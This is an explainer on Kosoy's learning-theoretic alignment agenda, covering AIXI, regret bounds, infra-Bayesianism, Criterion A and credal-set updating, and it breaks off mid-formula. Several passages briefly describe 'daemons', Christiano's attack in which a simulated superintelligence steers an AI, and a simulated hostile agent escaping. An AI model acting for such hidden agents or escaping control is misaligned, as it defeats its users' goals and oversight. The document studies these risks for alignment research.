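# The learning-theoretic alignment agenda: what it set out to prove and how far it says it has come

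## What is the learning-theoretic agenda?

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the goals its users actually have. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough that someone could write down a design for an AI and prove, under stated assumptions, that it is aligned. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician by training, set out the programme in 2018 and restated it in 2023. It has produced definitions, theorems about parts of the problem and many conjectures, but not yet such a proof for a realistic design.

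Kosoy had a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, before she turned to AI risk. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she traced the change to papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general intelligence, which she had found by chance. Once she could write an agent's values as a function and the agent as an optimiser of that function, she saw no mathematical reason why a very capable agent would care about humans. She began posting her own work on LessWrong, a web forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first organisations to work on catastrophic risk from AI, later began paying her for it. She and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal for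 the group, Kosoy says the theory can be used to analyse the threats that unaligned agents pose and to prove that protocols for aligning them work.

Agent foundations is the wider effort to say mathematically what an agent is, and MIRI's researchers had often approached it through the theory of proofs. Kosoy instead starts from learning theory, the mathematics of what one can infer from data and how much data it takes. She told Petillo that she thinks learning about an unknown environment captures most of what people mean by thinking, and that the recent success of machine learning supports this. She still does not focus on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works. She hopes to include such an account in her theory once someone finds it. The theory also has to cover humans, because an AI that learns values from people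 needs some model of them as agents with values.

The 2018 statement had four parts: a theory of learning agents general enough to serve as a definition of intelligence, methods for learning human values, protection against hostile agents that might arise inside an AI's reasoning, and an analysis of self-improvement. The 2023 restatement keeps the philosophy but organizes the foundational work around the gaps in Hutter's AIXI, an existing model of an ideal agent. It also adds Physicalist Superimitation, an informal candidate for an alignment protocol.

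### The case for proofs

An informal argument that an AI system is safe relies on a chain of judgements: that the training data reflect what users want, that the system learns the intended goal from the data, and that it keeps this goal in new situations. Any of these judgements may depend on an unstated assumption. A proof states its assumptions and derives its conclusion from them, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can examine the assumptions.

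Kosoy models this on cryptography. Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by showing that anyone who could break it quickly could also quickly solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but decades of failed attempts to find a fast method are evidence that it is. The scheme's security then depends on that one conjecture. Kosoy wants alignment to reach the same position, with every mathematical assumption either proved or about as well supported as the leading conjectures of complexity theory.

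She says that such a proof covers only the model, so someone would still have to verify that its assumptions hold in the system engineers actually build. A provably secure protocol, for example, does not protect a person who uses a birthday as a password. Checking the assumptions may take physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology as well as computer science. In 2018 she also expected that some numbers in the final risk analysis could not be derived from first principles. Researchers would have to estimate them from human brains, the history of evolution and experiments with weaker AI, and leave cautious margins for error.

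Kosoy wants to combine experiments with theory rather than rely on experiments alone. She argues that applying results from one system to a larger or different one requires a theory of how they carry over, and that with a sufficiently powerful AI there may be only one chance to get it right. She told Petillo that an AI that does nothing is safe but useless, and that people need systems strong enough to protect them against dangerous AI. Those systems must make long plans that go well beyond anything in human-generated training data, and she said it is extremely unclear whether they would remain aligned when doing so. Even without calculations, she expects the theory to improve people's informal reasoning, much as an engineer thinks better about engines once "heat" and "entropy" have exact meanings.

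The agenda takes in so many abstract questions partly because of a further argument. Suppose nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect anyone. An AI that has it for reasons its designers cannot explain is probably misaligned, because few possible designs are aligned and unexplained effects will tend to push a design away from them. The argument depends mostly on this second claim, which is a judgement about odds. A critic could agree that understanding is desirable and still think some gaps in it are harmless.

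The agenda assumes that intelligence has a mathematical theory. Kosoy concedes that nobody expects one for some subjects, such as Rococo architecture, but she argues that intelligence is different because humans evolved to survive in a prehistoric environment and still landed on the moon. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks for solving ancestral problems, it would be a surprising coincidence that those tricks also worked for rocketry. If it has a simple core, evolution had a fair chance of finding that core by trial and error, and the core would then work on other problems too. A commenter on the 2018 statement proposed a middle view, in which intelligence consists of many separate innovations that each help a little across a broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible but replied that only a few of the innovations would matter for qualitative performance. The moon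 landing is good evidence against unrelated tricks, but much weaker evidence for a simple core over the commenter's view, which would still allow a theory, though one with more parts.

### From policies to AIXI

Learning theory describes an agent by its interaction with an *environment*. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which may include a reward. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, based on the history of actions and observations so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation, based on the history and the latest action. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every possible history.

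Many results concern a simple kind of environment, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. For example, a board game is an MDP if the opponent chooses moves by a fixed rule based only on the current position, because how the players reached that position doesn't affect what happens next.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each course of events, such as the sum of all rewards. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. V(π, μ, T) denotes the expected total reward that policy π collects in environment μ over T steps.

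An agent that does not know its environment needs a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Occam's razor suggests that a reasonable prior for an agent that knows almost nothing should give more weight to simpler hypotheses. *Kolmogorov complexity* makes "simple" exact. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed universal computer. For example, a short program can output a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can output the results of a million coin flips. Choosing a different universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

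The *Solomonoff prior* gives each computable environment μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so a 20-bit hypothesis starts out with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. If the longer hypothesis correctly predicts every observation with certainty, while the shorter one assigns each a probability of 1/2, each observation halves the shorter one's relative weight. The two have equal weight after ten observations, and after twenty the longer one has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter.

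*AIXI* is the policy that combines these pieces. It maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior:

AIXI = the policy π that maximises Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ, T), summed over all computable environments μ.

AIXI weighs every computable environment, takes the action with the best expected outcome (allowing for what it would learn along the way), observes the result, updates and repeats. No computer can run it, because no program can work out in general what all other programs will do. Kosoy still starts from AIXI because it turns a loose description of intelligence (building models of the world and using them to plan towards goals) into a single mathematical object. The agenda's list of problems comes from AIXI's shortcomings, of which uncomputability is only the most obvious.

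### Regret and learnability

AIXI is the best policy on average over its prior, by definition. Nothing follows directly about how well it does in any one environment, and people live in one. Learning theorists measure performance in a particular environment by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for that environment:

Regret(π, μ, T) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ, T) − V(π, μ, T).

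An agent presses one of two buttons, left or right, at each step. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. A stubborn agent always presses left. A testing agent presses each button once and then keeps pressing the one that gave 1, except at steps 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, when it tries the other button again. In this example, the right button gives the reward of 1.

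| Steps T | Regret, stubborn agent | Regret, testing agent | Testing agent's loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The stubborn agent's regret is *linear*, meaning it grows in proportion to T. The agent does no better in the millionth step than in the first. The testing agent's regret is √T, which is *sublinear*. Its average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent has learned which button is better.

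The later tests are wasted in a world without noise, but they matter when rewards are noisy. Suppose the good button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the bad one with probability 0.4. An agent that tries each button once, commits to the better result and breaks ties by a coin flip will pick the wrong button 40% of the time, for an expected regret of about 800 over 10,000 steps. An agent that first tries each button 200 times has an expected regret of 40 during testing, but it then picks the wrong button less than once in 2,900 cases, so its total expected regret stays below 41. If the number of tests grows with the logarithm of T, regret remains sublinear.

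*Bayesian regret* is the average of regret over the prior, and it can make a bad agent look good. In the tidy buttons example, suppose the prior gives the right-hand button only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that pays. Over 10,000 steps, the stubborn agent has a Bayesian regret of 10 and the testing agent 100, even though the stubborn agent earns nothing if the right-hand button pays. Over a long enough time, the failure does show up in the average. Regret is never negative, so if an environment has prior weight w, the regret there is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. Sublinear Bayesian regret under a fixed prior therefore implies sublinear regret in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight.

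A class of environments is *learnable* if one agent can achieve sublinear regret in every environment of the class. The two-button class is learnable. Kosoy usually states the condition with a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, so the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A class is then learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has a loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that approaches 0 in every environment as γ approaches 1. A proof that a class is learnable is a *frequentist guarantee*, because it holds in each environment separately. AIXI has no such guarantee over all computable environments, since some of them allow mistakes that no agent can undo.

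These bounds matter for alignment because, if the reward measures what the user wants, a limit on regret also limits how far the agent falls short of the user's goals. That is a strong assumption, and the agenda includes work on value learning because the agent can't directly observe the true reward. The rate of learning also matters, since an AI that would eventually learn human values but needs far more data than anyone can supply is of no practical use.

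### One part of the agenda: infra-Bayesianism

Classical regret bounds usually assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, which is implausible for an agent inside a world much larger than itself. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Appel, drops this assumption. It lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst of them. Infra-Bayesianism is the agenda's best-known product, and many readers equate the two.

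Infra-Bayesianism is only one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, as Kosoy has had to explain repeatedly. She described it to Petillo as one of several ingredients that she adds to AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory. Another is metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the outputs. CORAL's current work is also broader than infra-Bayesianism. Of the three focus areas in Kosoy's funding proposal, only the one on several interacting agents explicitly relies on it; the others are metacognitive agents and a theory of how learners exploit a world composed of simpler parts. In Kosoy's 2023 *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is one heading in a syllabus that also includes complexity theory, functional analysis and game theory. A flaw in infra-Bayesianism would therefore damage several later constructions, but it would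 not weaken the case for a theory of agents or change the problems that such a theory has to solve.

### How firm each claim is

The agenda's claims range from finished theorems to sketches, often within a single forum post. Five labels separate them.

- A *theorem in a paper* has a full proof in an article, preprint or thesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which Kosoy announced on the Alignment Forum with Appel as first author, contains results of this kind, and so does her master's thesis on an infra-Bayesian version of problems like the two buttons. The label does not imply peer review.
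- A *result proved in a forum post* also has a written proof, but its only public scrutiny may be the comments of other readers. Infra-Bayesianism first appeared as a series of such posts.
- A *formal conjecture* is a statement whose terms all have exact definitions and which nobody has proved or disproved. One example is Kosoy's conjecture that randomly generated policies are mostly not agentic, by a measure that she defines.
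- An *informal proposal* still lacks some of those definitions, so there is nothing yet to prove. Physicalist Superimitation belongs here.
- A *refuted claim* is one with a known counterexample. In 2023 Kosoy conjectured that an AIXI policy essentially determines the utility function it maximises. A reader pointed out that one can change the utility of events that the policy never brings about, and she marked the conjecture as false in that form, while leaving open that a modified version might hold.

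## What would count as success on the agenda's own terms?

In 2018 Kosoy wanted performance guarantees, mainly regret bounds, strong and general enough to serve as a definition of intelligence. An agent would count as intelligent because it provably does well in a wide range of unknown environments, whatever algorithm it runs. She listed four flaws that keep AIXI from meeting this standard. It can fall into *traps*, irreversible transitions that lower the reward it can get. It assumes that nothing in the environment can alter its program. Its hypotheses leave out any world that contains something as complex as AIXI. And it seems likely to fail at puzzles in which someone predicts its choice. She also wanted an agent that runs in a feasible amount of time, but she put that after the question of how much data any agent would need.

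Her second demand concerned *value-learning protocols*, ways for an AI to learn what a person wants even though the person reasons imperfectly and may be open to manipulation. Copying the person is not enough. In Kosoy's example, someone refuses a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. They may dislike chess, not want the money or simply expect to lose, so an AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from the refusal whether it should play. One of her proposals was to let the AI offer advice and watch which advice the person adopts, since people can often recognise a good solution they could not have found. She wanted any such protocol to rest on a theory of imperfect rationality, in which a person could have definite values despite a limited range of hypotheses, random errors and occasional corruption by outside influences. The possibility of corruption led her to the odd conclusion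 that aliens who received a copy of a human brain but knew nothing of our universe could not work out its owner's values, because different surroundings might reprogram the brain in different ways.

The third demand was protection against *daemons*, hostile agents that an AI simulates while reasoning. A daemon might act through the AI's ordinary outputs. In a scenario described by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, a distant superintelligence simulates the AI's situation, and the AI concludes that it is probably inside the simulation and acts as the simulator wishes. Kosoy wanted to rule this out with the same regret bounds that guarantee alignment. A daemon might also exploit physical side effects of the computation, or break the AI's software from within. To guard against both, she suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data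 without decrypting them, though she expected it to slow the AI down greatly.

Kosoy put last recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, and gave it low priority because the idea had little rigorous support. A bad self-modification is a kind of trap, so as a provisional safeguard she suggested that the AI at first only propose changes and explain them honestly, leaving a human to approve them.

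### Five problems with AIXI

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy restated the foundational demands as five problems, each of which starts from something that AIXI lacks.

The first is *computational limits*. No computer can run AIXI. Admitting only programs that finish within some time limit usually gives an agent that could run in principle but would take far too long in practice. Efficient agents exist for some priors, such as those over MDPs with few states, but these priors exclude traps, usually don't favour simple hypotheses and are too limited to describe the real world. Kosoy therefore wants a *frugal universal prior*, which would favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough to describe the real world and permit efficient planning and learning.

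AIXI also lacks *frequentist guarantees*, which Kosoy needs because she counts an agent as having learned a fact only when it behaves as well as it could if it knew that fact. Traps are one obstacle to such guarantees. Suppose that action A leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in one environment and −1 in another, while action B does the reverse. An agent that picks A loses 2 per step in the second environment compared with the best action. An agent that flips a coin loses 1 per step on average in both, and no other policy achieves sublinear regret in both either.

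Ruling out traps does not remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after it types a 20-bit password, and a wrong attempt just sends it back to the start. One might hope for a bound of this form:

Regret ≤ C · K^α · D^β · T^δ, with δ less than 1.

Here K is the complexity of the environment, D is its *diameter* (the longest expected time an agent needs to get from one state to another, if it knows the way), T is the number of steps and the other letters are constants. In the password game, K is about 20 bits plus a constant, and D is under 40 steps. But the agent can only guess, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes. Each extra bit in the password roughly doubles the search but hardly changes K or D, so no bound of this form can hold.

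The remaining obstacle is *nonrealizability*, which means that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem. An agent can plan efficiently only with hypotheses simpler than itself, but the world is at least as complex as the agent. Even AIXI has this problem, because all its hypotheses are computable and a world that contains another AIXI is uncomputable.

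*Value ontology*, the third problem, arises because AIXI's utility function depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as how many strangers suffer from malaria. One workaround is to replace the real utility U(x), where x is the full state of the world, with its expected value given the observations d:

U′(d) = E[U(x) | d].

Suppose an aid agency can send either bed nets or drugs to a remote region and will never learn the result. In one possible world, nets would save 1,000 people and drugs none. In another, drugs would save 900 and nets none. The agency thinks the two equally likely, so U′, the expected number of lives saved, is 500 for nets and 450 for drugs, and it sends nets. Its regret measured by U′ is zero, but if the second world is the real one, 900 fewer people are saved than if it had sent drugs. A guarantee about U′ therefore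 need not carry over to U, the actual number saved. Kosoy adds that agents with different observations have no natural common prior, so this approach can't define exactly what it means for two of them to want the same thing.

The fourth problem is *Cartesian privilege*. AIXI measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of a program that predicts the agent's own observations. Physicists call a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are simple, whereas equations for the colours at each point on one person's retina would be very complicated. An agent like AIXI in effect assumes that it occupies a special place in the universe. Christiano's attack led Kosoy to formulate this problem. The hypothesis that someone is simulating this particular agent can look simple from the agent's point of view, because a hypothesis based on ordinary physics must also include extra information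 to locate the agent within the universe.

The last is the need for a *descriptive agent theory*. AIXI is an ideal agent for a given utility function, but people aren't ideal, and an AI that learns from them doesn't have their utility function in advance. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an intelligence score, essentially a policy's expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. The score depends heavily on the choice of universal computer, and it treats reward as something the agent observes. Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult because every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Even a rock is optimal if its goal is to lie still. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued from similar reasoning that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal an agent's goals. Kosoy disagrees, and the measure of agency she proposes penalises contrived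 interpretations like the rock's.

### What changed between 2018 and 2023

Between the two texts, some demands moved to a different place in the programme and others changed in substance.

| Demand | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient agent | Part of the theory, with the strictest version last | The first of the five problems |
| Good performance in each environment | The core of the definition of intelligence | Still central, with password games as a further obstacle |
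| Guarantees for several agents together | A test of the theory | A goal in its own right |
| Goals about things the agent cannot observe | No separate problem | A new key problem |
| No special place for the agent | Concern that the world can alter the agent's program | Wider concern about how the agent judges simplicity |
| An account of imperfect agents | Part of value learning | A problem about any system, human or not |
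| Protection against daemons | One of four main parts | Mostly part of the definition of alignment |
| Self-improvement | One of four main parts, at low priority | No part of its own, but a motive for metacognitive agents |
| Puzzles about predicted choices | A possible flaw in AIXI | No key problem, but a topic within infra-Bayesianism |

Value learning changed the most. The 2018 protocols relied on a human advisor who could take over from the AI or show it which actions were safe. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so in the middle of the AI's plans. An advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors, for example, cannot judge the next step when the AI is building one. Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem and added a remedy to her text, in which the advisor would keep a written "diary" of their reasoning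 and the AI would have to keep one in the same style. In her 2023 protocol, the AI would instead infer the user's goals from the computation that constitutes the user. This removes the need for a person who can follow the AI's plans, but it requires the descriptive theory of agents.

### Criterion A

The 2023 article also defines alignment. Under this definition, which Kosoy calls *Criterion A*, an AI is approximately aligned when it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's own beliefs.

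It can make sense to judge an AI by the beliefs of a person who knows less than it does. Suppose a traveller thinks a bridge is 90% likely to be sound. She values crossing safely at 10, a collapse at −100 and a detour at 0. Crossing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she takes the detour. An AI that starts from the same beliefs but can inspect the bridge will cross only if it is sound. By her beliefs, that has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she has good reason to want the AI. Its beliefs become better than hers because it has more evidence, which it interprets as she would.

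Kosoy divides the criterion into two halves. *Axiological alignment* means that the AI has the user's utility function, and it is more or less what other researchers call outer alignment. *Epistemic alignment* means that the AI starts from the user's beliefs. A second AI might share the traveller's values completely but start out certain that the bridge is sound. It would then cross without looking, which is worth −1 according to her beliefs.

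The epistemic half now covers most of what the 2018 programme assigned to protection against daemons. Researchers usually describe *inner misalignment* as a learning algorithm producing a model that is itself a hostile agent. In learning theory, such a model is a hypothesis. Kosoy argues that an AI whose starting beliefs are close enough to the user's will not settle on a hypothesis that the user would have rejected, such as the one in Christiano's attack. In another of her examples, an AI that dogmatically believes running a program never has side effects might simulate a hostile agent and let it escape.

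Many alignment researchers aim instead for *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Kosoy thinks this is not an especially natural concept and is therefore hard to formalize and build. She allows that weak versions may be feasible, including what she calls the Hippocratic principle (roughly, first do no harm). The drawback of her preference is that Criterion A, which describes an AI that already has the right goals, does not separately require that people be able to fix an AI with the wrong ones. Safety then depends entirely on the proof and its assumptions.

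### The dispute over regret bounds

In 2018, Taylor objected more broadly to using regret bounds in a definition of intelligence. Kosoy had suggested that humanity avoids irreversible disasters mainly because its environment is forgiving, so that a small group cannot easily destroy everyone. Taylor replied that people avoid such disasters by thinking and not only by learning, since nobody could work out how to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy answered that by "learning" she meant only that the agent starts out not knowing its environment, whatever reasoning it then uses.

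She illustrated the issue with a puzzle. A panel has two buttons, one of which sends you to heaven and the other to hell. You can't tell which is which, and if you press neither within a minute you go to hell anyway. No agent does well in both possible worlds, so a definition based on regret needs an assumption that excludes at least one of them. Taylor would exclude neither. She preferred to judge an agent by its average performance under a fixed prior, as in AIXI, and thought that guarantees for every environment suited limited tasks but not steering a civilisation.

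Kosoy's main reply was that such an agent can do very badly in the actual world. If its prior gives real weight to the idea that raising its left arm leads to hell, it will never raise the arm and so never find out otherwise. She called this *Bayesian paranoia*. She also thought that average performance does not explain why evolved minds work so well in new environments. Taylor answered that evolution selects from many priors those that suit our world, but conceded that Bayesian theory does not explain why any simple prior suits it.

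Kosoy also had a computational reason. She suspected, without proof at the time, that an efficient agent can approach the best average performance only for certain learnable classes. Her 2023 article points to a supporting hardness result. If an environment may contain traps, approximating the best policy is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method), even with a small number of hypotheses that involve no chance. This is an argument against using Taylor's alternative to build a real agent, but not against using it to define an ideal one.

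The best argument for Taylor's side came from Kosoy's own observation. If a fair coin inside the panel decides which button leads to heaven, the two environments become one, in which both buttons are equally good and regret is zero. Nothing has changed for the person at the panel, so whether she faces a trap depends on which uncertainty the theorist ascribes to her and which to the world. A definition of intelligence should not depend on that choice without a good reason. By 2023 Kosoy had moved some way towards this view. She still demanded frequentist guarantees, but she now blamed the difficulty with traps and passwords on how theorists usually define such guarantees, not on the agent.

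### Do humans have a utility function?

Criterion A presupposes that the user has a utility function, and critics often object that humans have none. Kosoy lists the reliance on expected utility as a "nonproblem". Theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, show that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Critics dispute individual conditions, but Kosoy replies that she takes the theorems as evidence, not proof, and that the large body of successful theory built on expected utility, including game theory and control theory, is stronger evidence. She would take an objection seriously if it came with a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

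Behavioural economists have documented many inconsistencies in people's choices. Kosoy suspects that much of this research doesn't replicate, but she cites no evidence for that. Her better argument is that people who learn of such an inconsistency usually recognise it as a mistake and change what they do, unless it is too minor to bother with. That suggests the inconsistency comes from limited computing power, missing information or noise rather than from what people fundamentally want. The argument is weaker for inconsistencies that survive reflection. Someone may think for years about two careers, still prefer neither even after one improves slightly, and not feel that this is an error.

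Kosoy also argues that alignment is inherently a normative problem. Anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe, or which AI people should build, already assumes that people have values and can choose according to them. She compares the idea of human values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reply to someone who denies that people have values at all, but it does not show that those values form a single utility function, since a person could have real values that leave some options unranked. To handle complications of this sort, such as a mind made up of several agents or preferences that shift over time, Kosoy proposes starting with the simplest model and extending it only once people understand it well and it has clearly failed.

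### Which demands could a theorem meet?

A regret bound, like a limit on running time, is a complete mathematical statement once the class of environments, the time horizon and the policies for comparison are fixed. The hoped-for bound in terms of complexity and diameter was precise enough for the password game to refute it.

The success condition for the frugal universal prior is only partly mathematical. Kosoy suggests ways to formalize efficient planning and learning, such as requiring a running time that grows no faster than some power of the length of the history. But the requirement that the prior be "rich enough for the real world" isn't mathematical until someone specifies which features of the world a hypothesis has to capture.

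For value ontology and Cartesian privilege, Kosoy wants a new formal language. A theorem can show that agents described in that language can learn, but not that the language is the right one. In 2018 she proposed settling such questions roughly as scientists do, by preferring the theory that is simple and agrees with intuition where intuition is reliable, then applying it to unfamiliar cases and seeing whether its answers come to seem right after reflection. She admitted that agreement is harder to reach than in science because intuitions differ from person to person.

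Criterion A is not yet an exact formula. "Approximately" has no number attached to it. The user's utility function and beliefs can't be defined exactly until someone solves the problem of descriptive agent theory, and the AI also needs a rule for distinguishing the user from the other agents in the world. Most of the foundational work therefore has to succeed before anyone can even state the theorem that would establish alignment.

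## What has been proved for an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong?

An agent's hypotheses can all be wrong, a situation called nonrealizability, because the agent can plan efficiently only with hypotheses simpler than itself, while the world that contains it is at least as complex as it is. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact Markov model of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states. The presence of other agents creates the grain of truth problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation ever finishes. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the subject, presents nonrealizability as the main motive for infra-Bayesianism. An agent that initially gives the truth zero probability can't reach it by Bayes' rule, however much data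 it gets.

An agent can still apply Bayes' rule when all its hypotheses are false. The rule shifts weight towards whichever hypothesis gave the data the highest probability, but that hypothesis may be useless for making decisions. Suppose an agent guesses a bit at each step and earns 1 for a correct guess, while a machine runs a copy of the agent's program and outputs the opposite bit. If the agent has no source of randomness, it never earns anything, whatever its prior. With a private coin it could earn 1/2 per step on average, but a Bayesian agent never expects to gain by flipping one, because under any single distribution over the next bit, some definite guess does at least as well as the coin.

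Some guarantees still hold with ordinary probabilities when every hypothesis is wrong. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a version of Solomonoff's method of prediction. If every second bit of a sequence follows a computable pattern, the method learns to predict those bits even when no program could produce the rest. The theorem covers only prediction, and the pattern must be deterministic.

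Another approach proves bounds that allow a permanent loss proportional to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If that distance adds 0.05 to the loss at each step, the bound allows a loss of 5,000 over 100,000 steps, and more data never reduces the allowed loss per step. Appel and Kosoy object that such results typically require the nearest hypothesis to be nearly right in every state. Realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail badly in others.

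### Credal sets and Murphy

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis need not assign exact probabilities to everything. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles. It has only a range of possible distributions for people's behavior, because people are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did last week.

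A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains their limits. These conditions cost nothing, because adding mixtures and limits to a set doesn't change the lowest expected reward that an action can have in it. If κ is the credal set, the agent chooses

a* = the action a that maximises min over ν in κ of E_ν[reward of a].

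This is the *maximin* rule. The agent acts as if an adversary called Murphy saw its choice and then picked the worst distribution in the set. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) explains that Murphy, who need not be a real opponent, represents caution about *Knightian uncertainty*, the part of one's ignorance that one can't put odds on.

The thesis illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Most people value a bet on red more when the ball comes from the first urn, and the same is true of a bet on black. No prior can explain both preferences, because if a winning ticket pays $100, a Bayesian's prices for the red and black tickets on either urn must add up to $100.

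Suppose a seller offers tickets on the second urn at $45 each. A Bayesian agent gives red a probability of 0.5, while a credal-set agent allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Offer | Bayesian agent's expected profit | Credal-set agent's worst expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if red, for $45 | +$5, buys | −$5, declines |
| $100 if black, for $45 | +$5, buys | −$5, declines |
| Both tickets, for $90 | +$10, buys | +$10, buys |

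The credal-set agent declines each ticket alone because Murphy can make that colour the rare one. He can't make both colours rare at once, so the two tickets together always pay $100. The Bayesian who bought the red ticket loses $5 on average if the urn holds 40 red balls, but gains $15 on average if it holds 60, a gain the credal-set agent misses.

Maximin also solves the guessing game. If the credal set contains every distribution over the next bit, any definite guess is worth 0 in the worst case. A coin flip is worth 1/2, as long as Murphy must choose before he sees how the coin lands. Randomising can therefore be strictly better than any definite choice, which never happens with a single prior.

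An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each of which may be a credal set (a set of probability distributions). For each hypothesis, the agent finds a policy's minimum expected utility across the distributions in the set. It then chooses the policy with the highest sum of these minimums, weighted by the prior. One hypothesis might be that every second bit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the others. This can be true of a sequence far too complex for the agent to simulate.

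Appel and Kosoy define this sense of truth precisely. An environment is *consistent* with a model if, after every history and every action, the actual distribution of the next observation lies in the set that the model allows. Several models can be true of the same environment. The agent's hypotheses no longer have to be complete, but at least one of them still has to be true. An agent can always meet that condition by including a hypothesis that allows everything, but a guarantee based on that hypothesis alone is very weak.

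### Updating without changing the plan

An agent that updates a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, can abandon a good plan for no good reason.

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins $90 if it is right.

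A plan to bet on red wins if the ball drawn is red or yellow. There are 30 red balls and, in the worst case, no yellow ones, so before the draw this plan is worth $30. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. There are always 60 of those, so it is worth $60, and the agent plans to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every possible composition of the urn. If there are B black balls, the probability of red is 30/(30 + B), which is lowest, at 1/3, when B is 60. The probability of black is B/(30 + B), which is 0 when B is 0. In the worst case, red is now worth $30 and black nothing, so the agent switches to red. Viewed in advance, this switch lowers the agent's overall guarantee from $60 to $30. This failure is called *dynamic inconsistency*. It happens because Murphy picks a different urn for each bet, and the agent no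 longer counts what each of those urns would have paid on yellow.

To fix this, the agent keeps that payment in its calculation. For each B, it uses the original probabilities of red and black, without rescaling them to sum to one, and adds the expected reward from the yellow case, which is 60 − B dollars. Betting on red is then worth 30 + (60 − B) dollars, which is $30 at worst. Betting on black is worth B + (60 − B) dollars, which is $60 whatever B is, so the agent sticks to its plan.

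An *infradistribution* is the general form of such a belief. It is a closed convex set of pairs (m, b), where m is a *measure* (like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be one) and b is a constant of at least zero. If f gives the reward in each possible case, its value under the infradistribution H is

E_H(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [m(f) + b],

where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. The agent normalises H so that a reward of 0 in every case has value 0 and a reward of 1 in every case has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is zero.

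Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the reward it would have received if L had not happened. Write [f, g] for a reward of f if L happens and g otherwise. The updated value of f is

(E_H[f, g] − E_H[0, g]) / (E_H[1, g] − E_H[0, g]).

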